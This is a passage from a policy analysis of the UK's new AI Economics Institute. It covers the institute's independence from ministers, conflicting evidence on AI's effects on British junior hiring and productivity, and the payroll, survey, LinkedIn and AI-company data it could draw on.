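The institute is much closer to the AI Security Institute than to the Office for Budget Responsibility on every test of independence. The founding paper does not use the word "independent". It gives the institute "the autonomy needed to move at pace", which covers working quickly but not publishing findings that ministers dislike.

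There is a good case for keeping the institute close to ministers. The law stops the OBR from considering the effects of alternative policies, so it cannot tell a Chancellor whether a wage subsidy would help young workers more than a training scheme. The institute can make that comparison before ministers decide, using plans they would not show to outsiders. An independent body's report, however good, might come months after the decision.

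Access to data is a weaker argument for keeping the institute close to government. Staff inside government may find it easier to use tax and employment records, but the founding paper says only that the institute will "explore" with the tax authority and the statistics office what they could share. The OBR also shows that an independent body can have strong rights to government information if Parliament grants them.

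The first argument against closeness to government is that ministers have a stake in what the institute finds. They want the fastest AI adoption in the G7 and have promised that working people will benefit, so they might not welcome a finding that fast adoption is depriving graduates of their first jobs. The institute differs most from AISI in this respect, because the company that built a model usually has to answer for any dangerous flaw AISI finds in it, whereas people will ask the government what it plans to do when the institute finds that AI is hurting workers.

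Ministers could influence the results without suppressing a finished report. They could ask the institute to study adoption first and job losses later, or leave an awkward paper unpublished on the grounds that it was only a draft. Staff who want another government job might also choose safer questions without being told to.

Johnson himself offers some protection against interference. He has a secure job and a reputation to defend, and his resignation in protest would embarrass any Chancellor. But this protection depends on one person, and he is unlikely to resign over less serious interference, such as a department delaying a working paper by three months.

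A separate legal form would not solve everything. In October the government chose one for its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be an independent non-profit organisation, according to Ingham. The lab will also start with up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, in the form of computing power, model credits and technical support. It will have more distance from ministers than the institute has, but it will depend more on AI companies. For a body that studies what those companies' products do to jobs, that could be a worse trade. (The institute already relies on some of them for data, a separate problem.)

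The government also has options between the two extremes. The Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the Home Office, was not set up by an Act of Parliament and takes most of its questions from ministers. But it publishes its reports, so everyone can see when ministers reject its advice. A protocol for government social research normally requires departments to publish finished research within twelve weeks.

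The institute could adopt a similar rule without new legislation or leaving the government. It could keep advice on unannounced policies private but publish its data analysis, models and scenarios by a fixed deadline, whatever they show. Ministers would still have economists close by, and outsiders could check the work.

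## What is already known about AI's effects on British jobs and productivity?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so economists had about three and a half years of British data by the time the institute opened. They have found no sign of mass job losses. Several have found weaker hiring in work that AI does well, especially for junior staff, but they disagree about how much of the weakness is due to AI. Experiments have shown large productivity gains on single tasks, but the evidence for gains across whole firms is much weaker.

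### Exposure and adoption

In *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Greater London Authority in April 2026, Dwan-O'Reilly estimated that at least 46 per cent of London's workers, about 2.4 million people, have jobs in which generative AI could automate some of the tasks. The UK figure is 38 per cent. London's is higher because so many of its jobs are in finance, IT, professional services and public administration. More than 300,000 Londoners, mostly in routine administrative jobs, are in the most exposed group.

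These figures are based on ratings by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, of how far AI could automate the tasks in each occupation. Dwan-O'Reilly combined the ratings with official data on who does which job, a method that does not require observing workplaces. The ratings reflect the AI models of early 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so the estimates are probably too low for what AI can do now.

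Exposure estimates also depend heavily on the definition. The International Monetary Fund classes around 70 per cent of British workers as exposed to AI, according to the UK government's evidence review, *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026). The IMF compares what AI can do with the human abilities each job requires, and it counts jobs that AI could enhance as well as those AI could take over. About half of the exposed workers are in jobs where AI seems more likely to help than to replace them, for example because mistakes could be serious and people want a human to be responsible. The review warned that researchers have done little to check such measures against what later happened to jobs.

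A job highly exposed to AI may be safe, even at a firm that uses it. AI may take over only the dull third of the job, and customers may buy more when the price falls. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, explained the effect of lower prices in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to write a research report, and competition then halves the price. If customers buy three times as many reports, researchers will have 50% more work. If customers buy only a few more, some researchers will lose their jobs. Klein Teeselink said economists know little about which occupations have customers who would buy much more.

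Adoption is much lower than exposure. In July 2025 only around one in five British firms used AI or planned to, according to the official survey that the government review cited. The share was 36 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, 23 per cent among mid-sized firms and 14 per cent among those with five to nine employees. Where a firm had adopted AI, fewer than a third of its employees used it. More recently, Dwan-O'Reilly put adoption at 26 to 35 per cent, based on reports from both workers and businesses, almost double the level two years earlier.

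Low adoption limits how much AI can have changed total employment so far. If a quarter of firms used AI and each cut a twentieth of its staff, employment would fall by 1.25 per cent, assuming the adopters were of average size. A fall that small would be hard to distinguish from the effects of interest rates, taxes and the pandemic.

### The case that AI has not reduced employment

In an April 2026 report published by the think tank Centre for British Progress, the economist Pedro Serôdio found no clear sign that generative AI had displaced workers on a large scale, according to Workplace Insight's *AI has yet to have any significant impact on UK employment levels*. Since ChatGPT's release, employment had grown by 5 to 10 per cent in the most exposed occupations, depending on the measure of exposure, and had fallen by 2 to 4 per cent in the least exposed.

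Serôdio later repeated the analysis with data for the year to March 2026 from the Annual Population Survey, a large official household survey. He compared an occupation more exposed to AI than 90 per cent of others with one more exposed than only 10 per cent. He reported in *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* that the first had grown between 1.7 and 6.1 per cent faster since ChatGPT came out.

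Programmers are a useful test because AI has changed their work so much. Their employment is below the peak it reached just after ChatGPT's release but still above its 2004 to 2019 trend, and the number of full-time coders rose by 18,000 in the latest year. Among related jobs, cyber security roles have roughly tripled since early 2021, while the number of web designers has fallen. Serôdio attributes this to employers moving software work between job titles far more than eliminating it.

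None of this shows that AI created jobs, and Serôdio does not argue that it did. The exposed occupations were already growing faster than the least exposed ones before ChatGPT was released. The least exposed occupations also make an awkward comparison group, because many are in construction, which has done so badly in Britain in recent years that office jobs look healthy by comparison. Planning approvals in England are down by about 37 per cent since 2019, and housing starts in London fell from 21,700 in 2022–23 to 4,200 two years later. AI could have eliminated some jobs in the exposed occupations even though they still grew faster than the least exposed ones.

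Asking employers directly avoids that problem. Serôdio's *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports an international survey in which British firms estimated that AI had reduced their employment by 0.14 per cent over three years. Across the roughly 34 million people in work, that would be fewer than 50,000 jobs. Managers may not know the true figure, particularly if AI slowed hiring slightly without anyone deciding to cut a post.

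### The case that AI has reduced junior hiring

Klein Teeselink reached a gloomier result in October 2025 using millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. He scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could do in half the usual time, then averaged these scores across each firm's staff to measure the firm's exposure to AI. More and less exposed firms followed similar trends until ChatGPT's release, then gradually diverged.

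Firms highly exposed to AI reduced total employment by 4.5 per cent on average, and junior posts by 5.8 per cent, relative to less exposed firms, according to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025). They also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise any vacancy. Average pay at these firms rose by more than £1,300, but mainly because fewer of their staff were juniors. Almost all of the job losses were at high-paying firms, where employment fell by 9.6 per cent. Serôdio describes the 4.5 per cent as the effect at "maximally exposed" firms. If so, the effect at an ordinary office employer would be smaller.

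The results for job advertisements changed two months later, in a December 2025 version of the paper. Klein Teeselink found that advertisements fell by 3.9 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure (roughly the difference between an average occupation and a fairly exposed one). The fall became statistically clear about seven months after ChatGPT's release and then deepened. But advertisements returned to their original level after around 20 months, according to the UK government. AI models improved throughout that period, so if firms had been replacing recruits with AI, the decline should have kept growing.

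Klein Teeselink later suggested a different explanation, telling Singh in May 2026 that the British results "could all just reflect uncertainty". Firms that had not automated anything may have put off hiring because they did not know whether they would still need people in a few years.

The adoption figures support this reading. Serôdio dates the 4.5 per cent fall to mid-2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, when well under a fifth of British firms were using AI. Adoption was surely higher among exposed firms, but if only those using AI had cut jobs, they would have had to cut far more than 4.5 per cent on average to produce the overall fall. It seems more likely that firms without AI also reduced their staff numbers, either because of what they expected from AI or for unrelated reasons.

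*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), another British study, found a longer-lasting weakness in vacancies. It estimated that vacancies in exposed occupations in the second quarter of 2025 were about 5.5 per cent lower than the earlier relationship between exposure and hiring would predict. It also estimated that the extra pay in exposed jobs shrank by nearly 12 per cent between 2017 and 2023–24. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can hardly explain all of that decline.

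The consultancy McKinsey found a larger gap in vacancies. Between 2022 and 2025, job advertisements fell by 38 per cent in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21 per cent in less exposed ones, according to the UK government. British hiring was weak across the economy, so attributing the full 38 per cent fall to AI would overstate its effect.

### Why the results differ

Serôdio and Klein Teeselink could both be right, because they measured different things.

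**Vacancies change before headcount.** Suppose a hypothetical occupation has 1,000 workers, and each year 100 leave and 100 join. If employers cut recruitment by a fifth, only 80 people would join. New entrants would notice straight away, but total employment would fall by just two per cent in the first year, which a survey of everyone in work would barely show.

**Employment can fall at some firms without falling across an occupation.** If a bank lets an analyst go and a small software company hires the same person as an analyst, Klein Teeselink's comparison of firms would show the bank's loss, but Serôdio's comparison of occupations would show no change.

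**The samples cover different people.** The Annual Population Survey includes people who have never used LinkedIn, such as many builders and care workers. LinkedIn has better data on office careers, but the data depend on users updating their profiles, and someone who has just lost a job may leave it listed for months.

**Economic problems unrelated to AI may have skewed both comparisons.** Serôdio's least exposed occupations include the struggling building trades, which would tend to hide harm from AI. Klein Teeselink's more exposed firms include technology and finance companies, which had expanded when borrowing was cheap and then faced rising interest rates. This would tend to exaggerate the harm from AI.

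Remote work makes the comparison even harder, because the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with. Software developers and accountants score highly on both measures, while roofers and electricians score highly on neither. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested whether AI or home working better explained the fall in junior hiring, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. When they analysed the two factors separately, a one standard deviation rise in either AI exposure or suitability for home working was associated with a fall of 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both together, the effect of home working remained, but the effect of AI shrank to between minus 0.4 and plus 0.3 points, statistically no different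 from zero.

Remote work could plausibly discourage firms from hiring beginners, who learn partly by overhearing colleagues and asking quick questions. At home they learn more slowly, and each question takes more of a senior colleague's time. But the timing fits less well, because offices emptied in 2020, while Klein Teeselink's firms with more and less exposure to AI moved together until late 2022. If remote work were the full explanation, the gap should probably have opened sooner, unless firms took a couple of years to realise that home working would last.

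Youth unemployment figures can't settle whether AI is reducing employment either. According to Serôdio, employment among 16- to 24-year-olds has fallen most steeply in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which score low for exposure to AI. The UK government says hospitality alone accounted for 53 per cent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. Higher minimum wages for young people and higher hiring costs are more likely causes there than AI. The same review reports that the number of 16- to 24-year-olds in computer programming fell by 44 per cent in 2024, which looks more like an effect of AI, but official estimates for such small groups can jump from year to year.

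### The American comparison

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of workers up to June 2026. Payroll records have an advantage over LinkedIn profiles because they show whom an employer paid each month.

Like Serôdio in Britain, they found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in less exposed ones it grew by about 10 per cent. Relative to the less exposed occupations, that is a fall of about 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

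*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds two details that point towards AI. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist with the work. The gap remains after adjusting for remote work and exposure to interest rates, which is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Schindler's result, although the two teams measured different outcomes: the number of young people in work and the junior share of new hires.

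The researchers do not say that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the exact method. Still, the gap has kept growing for a year after the first paper, which makes it harder to dismiss than Klein Teeselink's British one, which partly closed. AI probably explains some of the American gap, but the evidence for an effect in Britain is weaker.

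A newer paper, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), found that the junior share of staff fell at companies that use generative AI, mainly because they took on more senior staff. It used 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job advertisements from 41 countries. The researchers identified companies that actually use generative AI by the skills in their advertisements, which is a big improvement on exposure scores, and compared these companies' foreign branches with similar branches of other firms. If an office with ten juniors and ten seniors adds five seniors, the junior share drops from 50 to 40 per cent, but all ten juniors keep their jobs. That is much better for today's juniors than being replaced by AI, though a graduate looking for a first job gains little from the five new posts.

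### From faster tasks to more productive firms

The government's AI Security Institute and the Future of Work Unit tested AI's effect on productivity directly in a pilot with 500 people recruited online to represent the British workforce. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes four exercises based on activities that are common to many occupations and require no specialist knowledge. The researchers gave a random half of the participants access to an AI model from early 2025, and the others worked without it. Random assignment means that any clear difference between the two groups should be due to AI.

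Participants with AI scored 25 per cent higher on average and earned 61 per cent more points per minute, but they did not finish significantly faster overall. The results varied a lot between activities:

| Activity | Quality | Time taken | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | 22% higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | 23% higher | No clear change | No clear change |
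| Organising and planning work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Explaining what information means | No clear change | 42% less | 102% higher |

Only one activity shows a clear gain in points per minute, so the 61 per cent average is a poor guide to ordinary work. The measure also gives the same result for a score of 10 in five minutes as for a score of 20 in ten. That may be fair for a rough first draft, but an employer would rather wait ten minutes for a correct safety notice than get a half-correct one in five.

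The sample was also small. If each participant did one exercise, each group had only about 60 people per activity, and the AI Security Institute calls the results preliminary. An AI system graded the answers, and its agreement with human graders was weakest for planning, the one activity with no gain. So AI may be little help with planning, or the grading may have been too unreliable to detect the help it gave. Today's models are far better than those of early 2025, which is another reason to repeat the test. The AI Security Institute was already planning to test more activities and to run a separate test in which AI agents do the work with little human input.

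Even a reliable gain on a task may do little for a firm. Suppose a solicitor spends a tenth of the week explaining documents to clients, and AI cuts that time by 42 per cent. This frees about four per cent of the week. The firm gains if the solicitor fills that time with paid work, but not if the work then has to wait for an overloaded partner's approval. Checking the AI's explanations would also use up some of the time saved. The firm has to pay for software and training and work out new routines, so its productivity may fall before it rises.

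Evidence from firms is consistent with much smaller gains than those in experiments. In DSIT's adoption survey, 56 per cent of firms that used AI reported higher productivity, and most put the improvement at up to 20 per cent. These were the firms' own estimates, and the government review found little robust statistical evidence that firms with more AI are more productive. Serôdio cites a study of about 12,000 European firms which found that AI raised productivity by around four per cent, through investment in AI rather than cutting staff. If a quarter of British firms made the same gain, again assuming they were of average size, average productivity would rise by about one per cent, which is no more than a good year's growth.

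### What workers and employers report

People are much more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than the employment figures would suggest. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports an April 2026 survey in which 69 per cent of the public were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. It also found that 57 per cent of the public thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates, compared with 37 per cent of employers. The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over, including 1,215 workers, along with 506 senior managers at firms with more than ten employees and separate samples of students and young people.

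The public and employers also differ on what AI is doing now. Among the public, 32 per cent said AI was already mainly replacing workers. Only 15 per cent of employers said this of their own organisation, while 54 per cent said it was mainly assisting staff. The answers are compatible because the public were judging jobs in general, often from the news, while managers were judging their own firms. Managers also have an obvious incentive to say that AI is assisting staff rather than replacing them.

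The employers' expectations are more worrying than their reports. Most (59 per cent) thought it likely that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, a prediction that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in 2025 and has since softened. Just over half (51 per cent) expected companies to spend the savings from AI on more AI rather than on new roles. Managers who believe this may stop recruiting trainees now, which could harm young workers before AI can do their jobs. Klein Teeselink thinks this kind of caution could explain his results.

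The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, asked workers about AI in a study backed by the Trades Union Congress. Four per cent said they had already lost a job because of AI, Eastern Eye reported. Twenty per cent said AI had improved their working lives, while 21 per cent said it had made their jobs worse. IPPR argued that workers need a meaningful say in how employers use AI, or a small number of firms and shareholders could capture the gains.

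Four per cent of Britain's workforce would be well over a million people, and is almost thirty times the 0.14 per cent that firms reported. Part of the difference arises because the firms gave a net figure. Someone who lost a job to AI and found another counts in IPPR's total but may leave overall employment unchanged. But workers also seldom know why their employer cut a post. A company that is short of money may prefer to tell staff and investors that it is modernising, and a worker may blame AI for a redundancy that would have happened anyway. When the true number is small, even a few mistaken answers can inflate the estimate a lot.

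Workers are much more reliable on how AI has changed the jobs they still have than on how many jobs it has eliminated. They know whether it took away the tedious parts, increased their workload or let a manager watch them more closely, none of which payroll records show. Their answers can understate job losses as well as overstate them, because they leave out the young people whom firms never hired.

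## Where will the institute's data come from?

No British dataset records both how people use AI at work and what happens to their jobs. The institute therefore has to combine tax records, official surveys, LinkedIn data and information from companies. It also proposes in its prospectus to look for ways to link public and private data. When the institute opened in June 2026, only the LinkedIn partnership had produced results. The government had not yet worked out which tax records the institute could use, and companies had promised to help on terms that let them choose what to share.

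### Tax and payroll records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, has the fullest record of who works for whom. Whenever employers pay their staff, they must report each person's pay and tax, along with details such as date of birth and National Insurance number. The reports cover about 30 million employees. Researchers could use them to see when a firm hired someone, what it paid them and where they worked next.

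The reports do not include occupations, so researchers cannot tell a trainee auditor from a receptionist on the same salary. They give hours only in bands too broad for calculating output per hour precisely. Self-employed people appear in annual tax returns instead, often more than a year after they did the work. VAT returns add a firm's turnover and total purchases, but not what it spent on AI.

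By early December the government did not appear to have announced any agreement on which data the institute could use from HMRC or the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

### Official surveys

ONS surveys can fill some of the gaps. Researchers can also apply to use the microdata, meaning the individual answers behind the published totals.

The best-known survey, the Labour Force Survey, asks people about their jobs, hours and qualifications, and produces the official unemployment rate. It has had serious problems since the pandemic. The share of approached households that took part fell from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 17 per cent by the summer of 2023. The ONS suspended the main figures that October and brought them back in February 2024, labelled as still in development. It has since resumed interviewing people at home and approached more households, and it has spent years building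 a replacement survey.

A low response rate makes the results less precise and can also bias them. A young renter who works long hours is harder to reach than a retired homeowner. The ONS can give more weight to the young renters who do answer, but this helps only if they resemble the ones who don't.

The survey's estimates are least reliable for small groups. Suppose, for illustration, that the survey reaches one adult in a thousand and Britain has 30,000 junior accountants. The estimate for junior accountants would rest on about 30 people, and if three happened to drop out of the survey, employment in the group would seem to fall by ten per cent. The Annual Population Survey, which Serôdio used to compare occupations, draws heavily on the same interviews and shares these weaknesses.

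The Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings is more reliable on pay, because employers fill it in from their records and the law requires them to reply. It also gives each person's occupation. But it covers only about one employee job in a hundred, so a firm with 200 staff would have around two in the sample.

None of these surveys shows which firms use AI. The ONS collects that information in a regular, voluntary survey of businesses. *AI adoption rises in UK without widespread job losses* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, among firms with at least ten employees, the survey found the share using AI rose from about 12 per cent in late 2023 to 35 per cent. Other figures are quite different. techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) puts adoption across the economy at 25 per cent. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais)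 found that over half of the small and medium-sized firms that answered a British Chambers of Commerce survey in early 2026 were using AI.

The surveys cover different firms at different times, and businesses that join a chamber of commerce and answer its questions may be unusually keen on new technology. "Using" AI can also mean very different things. Most of the users that Bharier and colleagues studied relied on general tools such as ChatGPT, while around one firm in ten had AI built for its own needs. Firms with their own systems were about three times as likely to have restructured jobs. A survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI would not distinguish an accountant who occasionally drafts an email with ChatGPT from a firm that has automated its bookkeeping.

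### How researchers can link public records

Payroll records show who got hired, and surveys show what they do and whether their employer uses AI. Studying all three together requires linking the records, and the law restricts how that can be done. HMRC staff commit a crime if they disclose information about an identifiable taxpayer without legal authority.

The main route for research is the Digital Economy Act 2017. Under the Act, public bodies can share data for research in the public interest once someone has removed the details that identify people. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS, has to approve the researchers, the project and the organisation that processes the data. In practice it works roughly like this:

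1. The researchers explain what they want to find out and which records they need. The bodies that hold those records decide whether to supply them.
2. An approved organisation matches people across the datasets, using details such as names and dates of birth, and then replaces those details with a code.
3. The researchers analyse the linked records inside a secure system. They cannot download them.
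4. Staff check the results before release, so that nobody can identify a person or a small firm from a table.

The first step could be the hardest, because the Act allows public bodies to share data but does not oblige them to. HMRC could refuse a project it considers too risky or too much work. The institute's staff would probably need the same approvals as university researchers. Researchers who use this route are normally expected to publish their results, which would be a useful check on the institute, since it has promised to publish only "selected analysis".

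Matching a person's records across departments is difficult. Kendall (2025) told a parliamentary committee in December that the government was still developing common standards for recording basic facts about a person, such as name, date of birth and country of birth. If one department has "Kate" at an old address and another has "Katherine" at a new one, software may treat her as two people. Young adults move house often, so poor matching could leave out many of the people whose first jobs the institute most wants to study.

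Firms are easier to match, because the ONS keeps a register of businesses that draws on their payroll and VAT records. The institute might therefore do well to start by linking firms' AI use to their total hiring, and add details about individual workers later.

### LinkedIn and a smaller purchase

The institute took over a data partnership that the Future of Work Unit had agreed with LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns. The first results appeared on 8 June in the UK government's *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026).

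LinkedIn's data cover job titles, seniority, hiring, job advertisements, and the skills that candidates have and employers want. They are also available quickly, as the June paper had figures for April. It tracked entry-level hiring in 38 occupations, of which 30 were declining. The Labour Force Survey could not do this reliably, for the reasons above.

LinkedIn has more than 40 million members in the UK, but only about 34 million people there are in work, so many members must be people without jobs, such as students and retired people, and some profiles have probably been abandoned. *Linking survey and LinkedIn data* (2024) found that employment status, education and income strongly affect who has an account. The UK government accepts that the data are not fully representative and recommends using them alongside official records.

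It is not clear whether the institute's researchers can analyse individual profiles or receive only totals. The June paper uses LinkedIn's index of how hard it is for employers to fill jobs, and its minimum number of hires for including an occupation. This suggests that LinkedIn prepared at least some of the figures. If so, outside economists cannot easily test how a different definition of "entry-level" would affect the results.

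LinkedIn has a separate deal with the Department for Work and Pensions and Skills England, the government's skills agency. LinkedIn agreed to share anonymised data on jobs, skills, hiring and people's moves between employers, according to the UK government's *LinkedIn and government join forces to help jobseekers build their careers*. Some of this data would be just as useful to the institute.

In August the government also bought a year's access to data from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks firms' workforces, for at most £80,000. According to DSIT's procurement notice, the data include job advertisements, employee profiles and staff movements at individual firms. Officials want to compare the skills at firms that adopt AI with those at firms that don't, repeat published studies of young workers, and build an early warning system for job losses.

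The notice names AISI and the Future of Work Unit rather than the institute, although the unit had been part of the institute since June. It also says the contract should eventually pass to the Cabinet Office, which therefore seems a little more likely to be the institute's second parent department. The purchase seems good value, because it should let the institute check some of the disputed findings on junior hiring for less than the annual cost of one economist. But workforce data based on online profiles have many of the same gaps as LinkedIn's.

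### What 37 organisations have pledged

The government also asked employers to share data on how they use AI, through a voluntary pledge called the AI Adoption Insights agreement. The best count of signatories is the 37 organisations listed on the agreement's own page. Two of them, techUK and the British Chambers of Commerce, mainly represent other businesses. The government's announcements on 8 June gave lower numbers. The AI Economics Institute counted "more than 20" major companies, while the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* said "more than 30" and listed 33 names. That press release omitted Amazon Web Services, Cisco, National Grid and Xero, which are on the agreement's page.

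The signatories include BT, EDF, HSBC, Rolls-Royce and the law firm Linklaters. More than a dozen sell software, cloud computing or advice on technology. None are supermarkets, hotel chains, care providers or housebuilders. Their data can show how large, technically confident firms use AI, but it is a poor guide to the average employer. The British Chambers of Commerce could help with small firms if it shared its survey data.

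According to *AI and the workforce* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm CMS, the government wants to know how AI is changing roles, skills, job quality and the number of people firms employ. But the signatories have promised to share only aggregated data, which "may include" examples of AI use, support for staff and changes to business processes. The agreement does not mention redundancies or hiring. The government also told firms that they need not share sensitive information and "remain in control" of what they provide.

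Companies also have no common format for reporting their use of AI. If BT reported the share of its staff with access to an AI assistant, and EDF reported how many projects it had started, the institute could not combine the two figures. It could still learn a lot from the examples. A detailed account of why a project failed might be more useful than another adoption percentage, though companies are likely to leave such accounts out.

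The loose terms probably helped attract signatories. Some businesses feared that a voluntary request could later become a demanding reporting duty, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times article. techUK signed but still wants to know what data firms will share and how the government will store, link and use it. The signatories agreed to meet after six months, around 8 December 2026, to review progress. A short list of questions that every firm answers in the same way would be a good result.

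### The Joint Statement with four AI companies

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft can see how people use their AI systems, often across millions of conversations. In the Joint Statement that the AI Economics Institute published on its first day, they committed to "close collaboration" with the government. They said this would include forming partnerships to anticipate and shape AI's economic effects and sharing "insights" about AI use in the UK, building partly on data and analysis they already publish.

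An insight could be a detailed monthly table or a few slides. The companies did not promise raw data, separate British figures, common definitions or regular updates, and they did not give the institute's researchers a right to check their results. The statement also says the government will use its own survey and administrative data for policy research. It mentions no other use for this data and does not offer the companies access to it.

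The government promised to set up a working group with the four companies by the end of June 2026. By early December it appeared to have announced neither the group's creation nor its members, though the group may have met privately. The Joint Statement left nearly all the details to later talks, so this is the part of the institute's data plans where an update would be most useful.

### What the companies' usage data show about Britain

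The Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic has published since February 2025, is an example of the data the institute might receive. Software samples conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and matches each one to a task on a US government list of occupational tasks. It also estimates whether the user handed over the whole task or worked through it with Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic added figures for individual countries.

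The index showed that Claude use per working-age person was much higher in Britain than the world average. It can also show which tasks are most common there. If British users started asking for far more help with reconciling accounts, the index could show the change well before an annual survey did.

But it would not show who was asking. A request for help with accounts could come from an accountant, a student or a café owner who used to pay an accountant, and each would mean something different for jobs. The country figures in that release covered personal Claude accounts. Anthropic also analysed how businesses connect their own software to Claude, but did not break those results down by country. That is a serious gap, because a firm that automates a whole process is likely to do it through such a connection. Claude is also only one of several popular systems, and its users may do different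 work from people who use Microsoft's Copilot.

The unit of measurement also affects how widespread AI use appears. OpenAI has analysed its customers' use by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. It found that more senior and more intensive users mostly worked with its coding agent, according to the Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. An agent can process a huge amount of text for one programmer, so adoption would look much more concentrated in a few jobs if the institute counted tokens than if it counted people. The institute should therefore ask all four companies for both counts.

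### An example: junior hiring in accountancy firms

The LinkedIn figures would not be enough to answer ministers who asked whether AI has reduced the hiring of juniors at accountancy firms. They show that hiring of entry-level accountants was down 29 per cent in April 2026, about twice the fall for the whole market. But many accountants work for banks, supermarkets and other employers, and the figure does not separate firms that use AI from firms that don't.

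To answer the question properly, the institute would need to join several datasets, each of which would mislead on its own.

| Dataset | What it adds | Main problem if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC payroll records | Every young employee a firm hires | Counts a 22-year-old receptionist as a junior accountant |
| ONS business register | Which employers are accountancy firms | No information on who the new staff are |
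| Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings | Occupation, hours and pay | Too few people at any one firm |
| LinkedIn or Revelio data | Job titles, seniority and advertisements | Misses trainees without an online profile |
| ONS business survey | Whether a firm uses AI | Covers only some firms and does not show why hiring changed |
| AI companies' usage data | Which accounting tasks people give to AI | Cannot tell an accountant from a café owner |

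With the records joined, researchers could compare firms before and after they adopted AI. In an invented example, adopters hire 80 juniors for every 100 they hired the year before, while similar firms without AI hire 90. The institute could reasonably attribute at most 10 of the adopters' 20 fewer hires to AI, because hiring also fell by 10 at the firms that did not use it.

In January 2026 the government stopped funding most master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over, which accountancy firms had used heavily to train graduates. Large firms were more likely than small ones to have many such apprentices, and they are also more likely to use AI. If the institute simply compared firms that use AI with firms that don't, it could therefore mistake the effects of the funding cut for effects of AI. It would need to compare firms of similar size that had relied on apprenticeships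 to a similar extent, so it would also need apprenticeship records.

The date when each firm began to use AI seriously would be the hardest information to find. The company pledge doesn't help, because none of the four biggest accountancy firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) has signed it. The accounting software companies Sage and Xero have signed, but they promised data about their own businesses rather than their customers'. The simplest solution may be for the ONS to ask firms, in a compulsory survey, when they started using AI and for which tasks. It could then link the answers to payroll records without help from any AI company.

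### Can the institute rely on data that companies choose to share?

Companies that sell AI have a stake in the institute's findings and decide which of their data it gets. Without falsifying anything, a company could share figures on how much time its customers save and leave out how many of them have stopped hiring graduates. Shearer and Davies, writing in the journal Renewal before the institute existed, criticised Labour's deference to large technology companies and called for independent research on AI. Microsoft's position is especially awkward because it signed both the Joint Statement and the employers' pledge, and owns LinkedIn.

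The best defence of using AI companies' data is that nobody else can see AI use on this scale. The ONS can ask a firm whether it uses AI, but few managers could list the hundreds of tasks their staff give it each week. The companies' interests also differ. Some benefit from reassuring the public about jobs, while others may attract customers and investors by warning that their products can do much of the work people do. With data from four rivals, the institute could at least check whether the same trends appear in each company's data.

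The institute should use the AI companies' data, but it should not let them choose what to measure each time. It could agree a fixed set of British figures, such as use by task, industry and size of customer, and have the companies supply them every quarter for several years. That would make it harder for them to drop a figure that became embarrassing. The institute could also compare the results with ONS surveys, to which AI companies have no special access.

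Voluntary arrangements like this can work. The director of Smart Data Research UK, which helps researchers use companies' data, wrote that its pilot projects had shown voluntary sharing to be feasible and valuable, but that "there are limits to corporate goodwill" (Cuddeford, 2025). If goodwill runs out, the government could turn to the ONS, which has legal powers to require larger businesses to provide data for official statistics. Nobody appears to have tested those powers on records of AI use, and a company might argue that they don't cover data it holds abroad. But the possibility of using them gives the government some bargaining power, and it would be sensible to get legal advice before the institute comes to depend on the companies' data.

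## How can evidence on AI be turned into a forecast for the economy?

Data on hiring and AI use describe the past, so the institute needs a model to estimate what AI might do to the economy by 2030. Any model depends on numbers that nobody has measured yet. In its prospectus, the institute criticised existing models for relying on "untested assumptions" about how widely firms will adopt AI, how easily one kind of work can replace another, how workers move between jobs and how demand responds. The criticism is fair, and a calculation with only four inputs can show how much these assumptions matter.

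### The basic calculation

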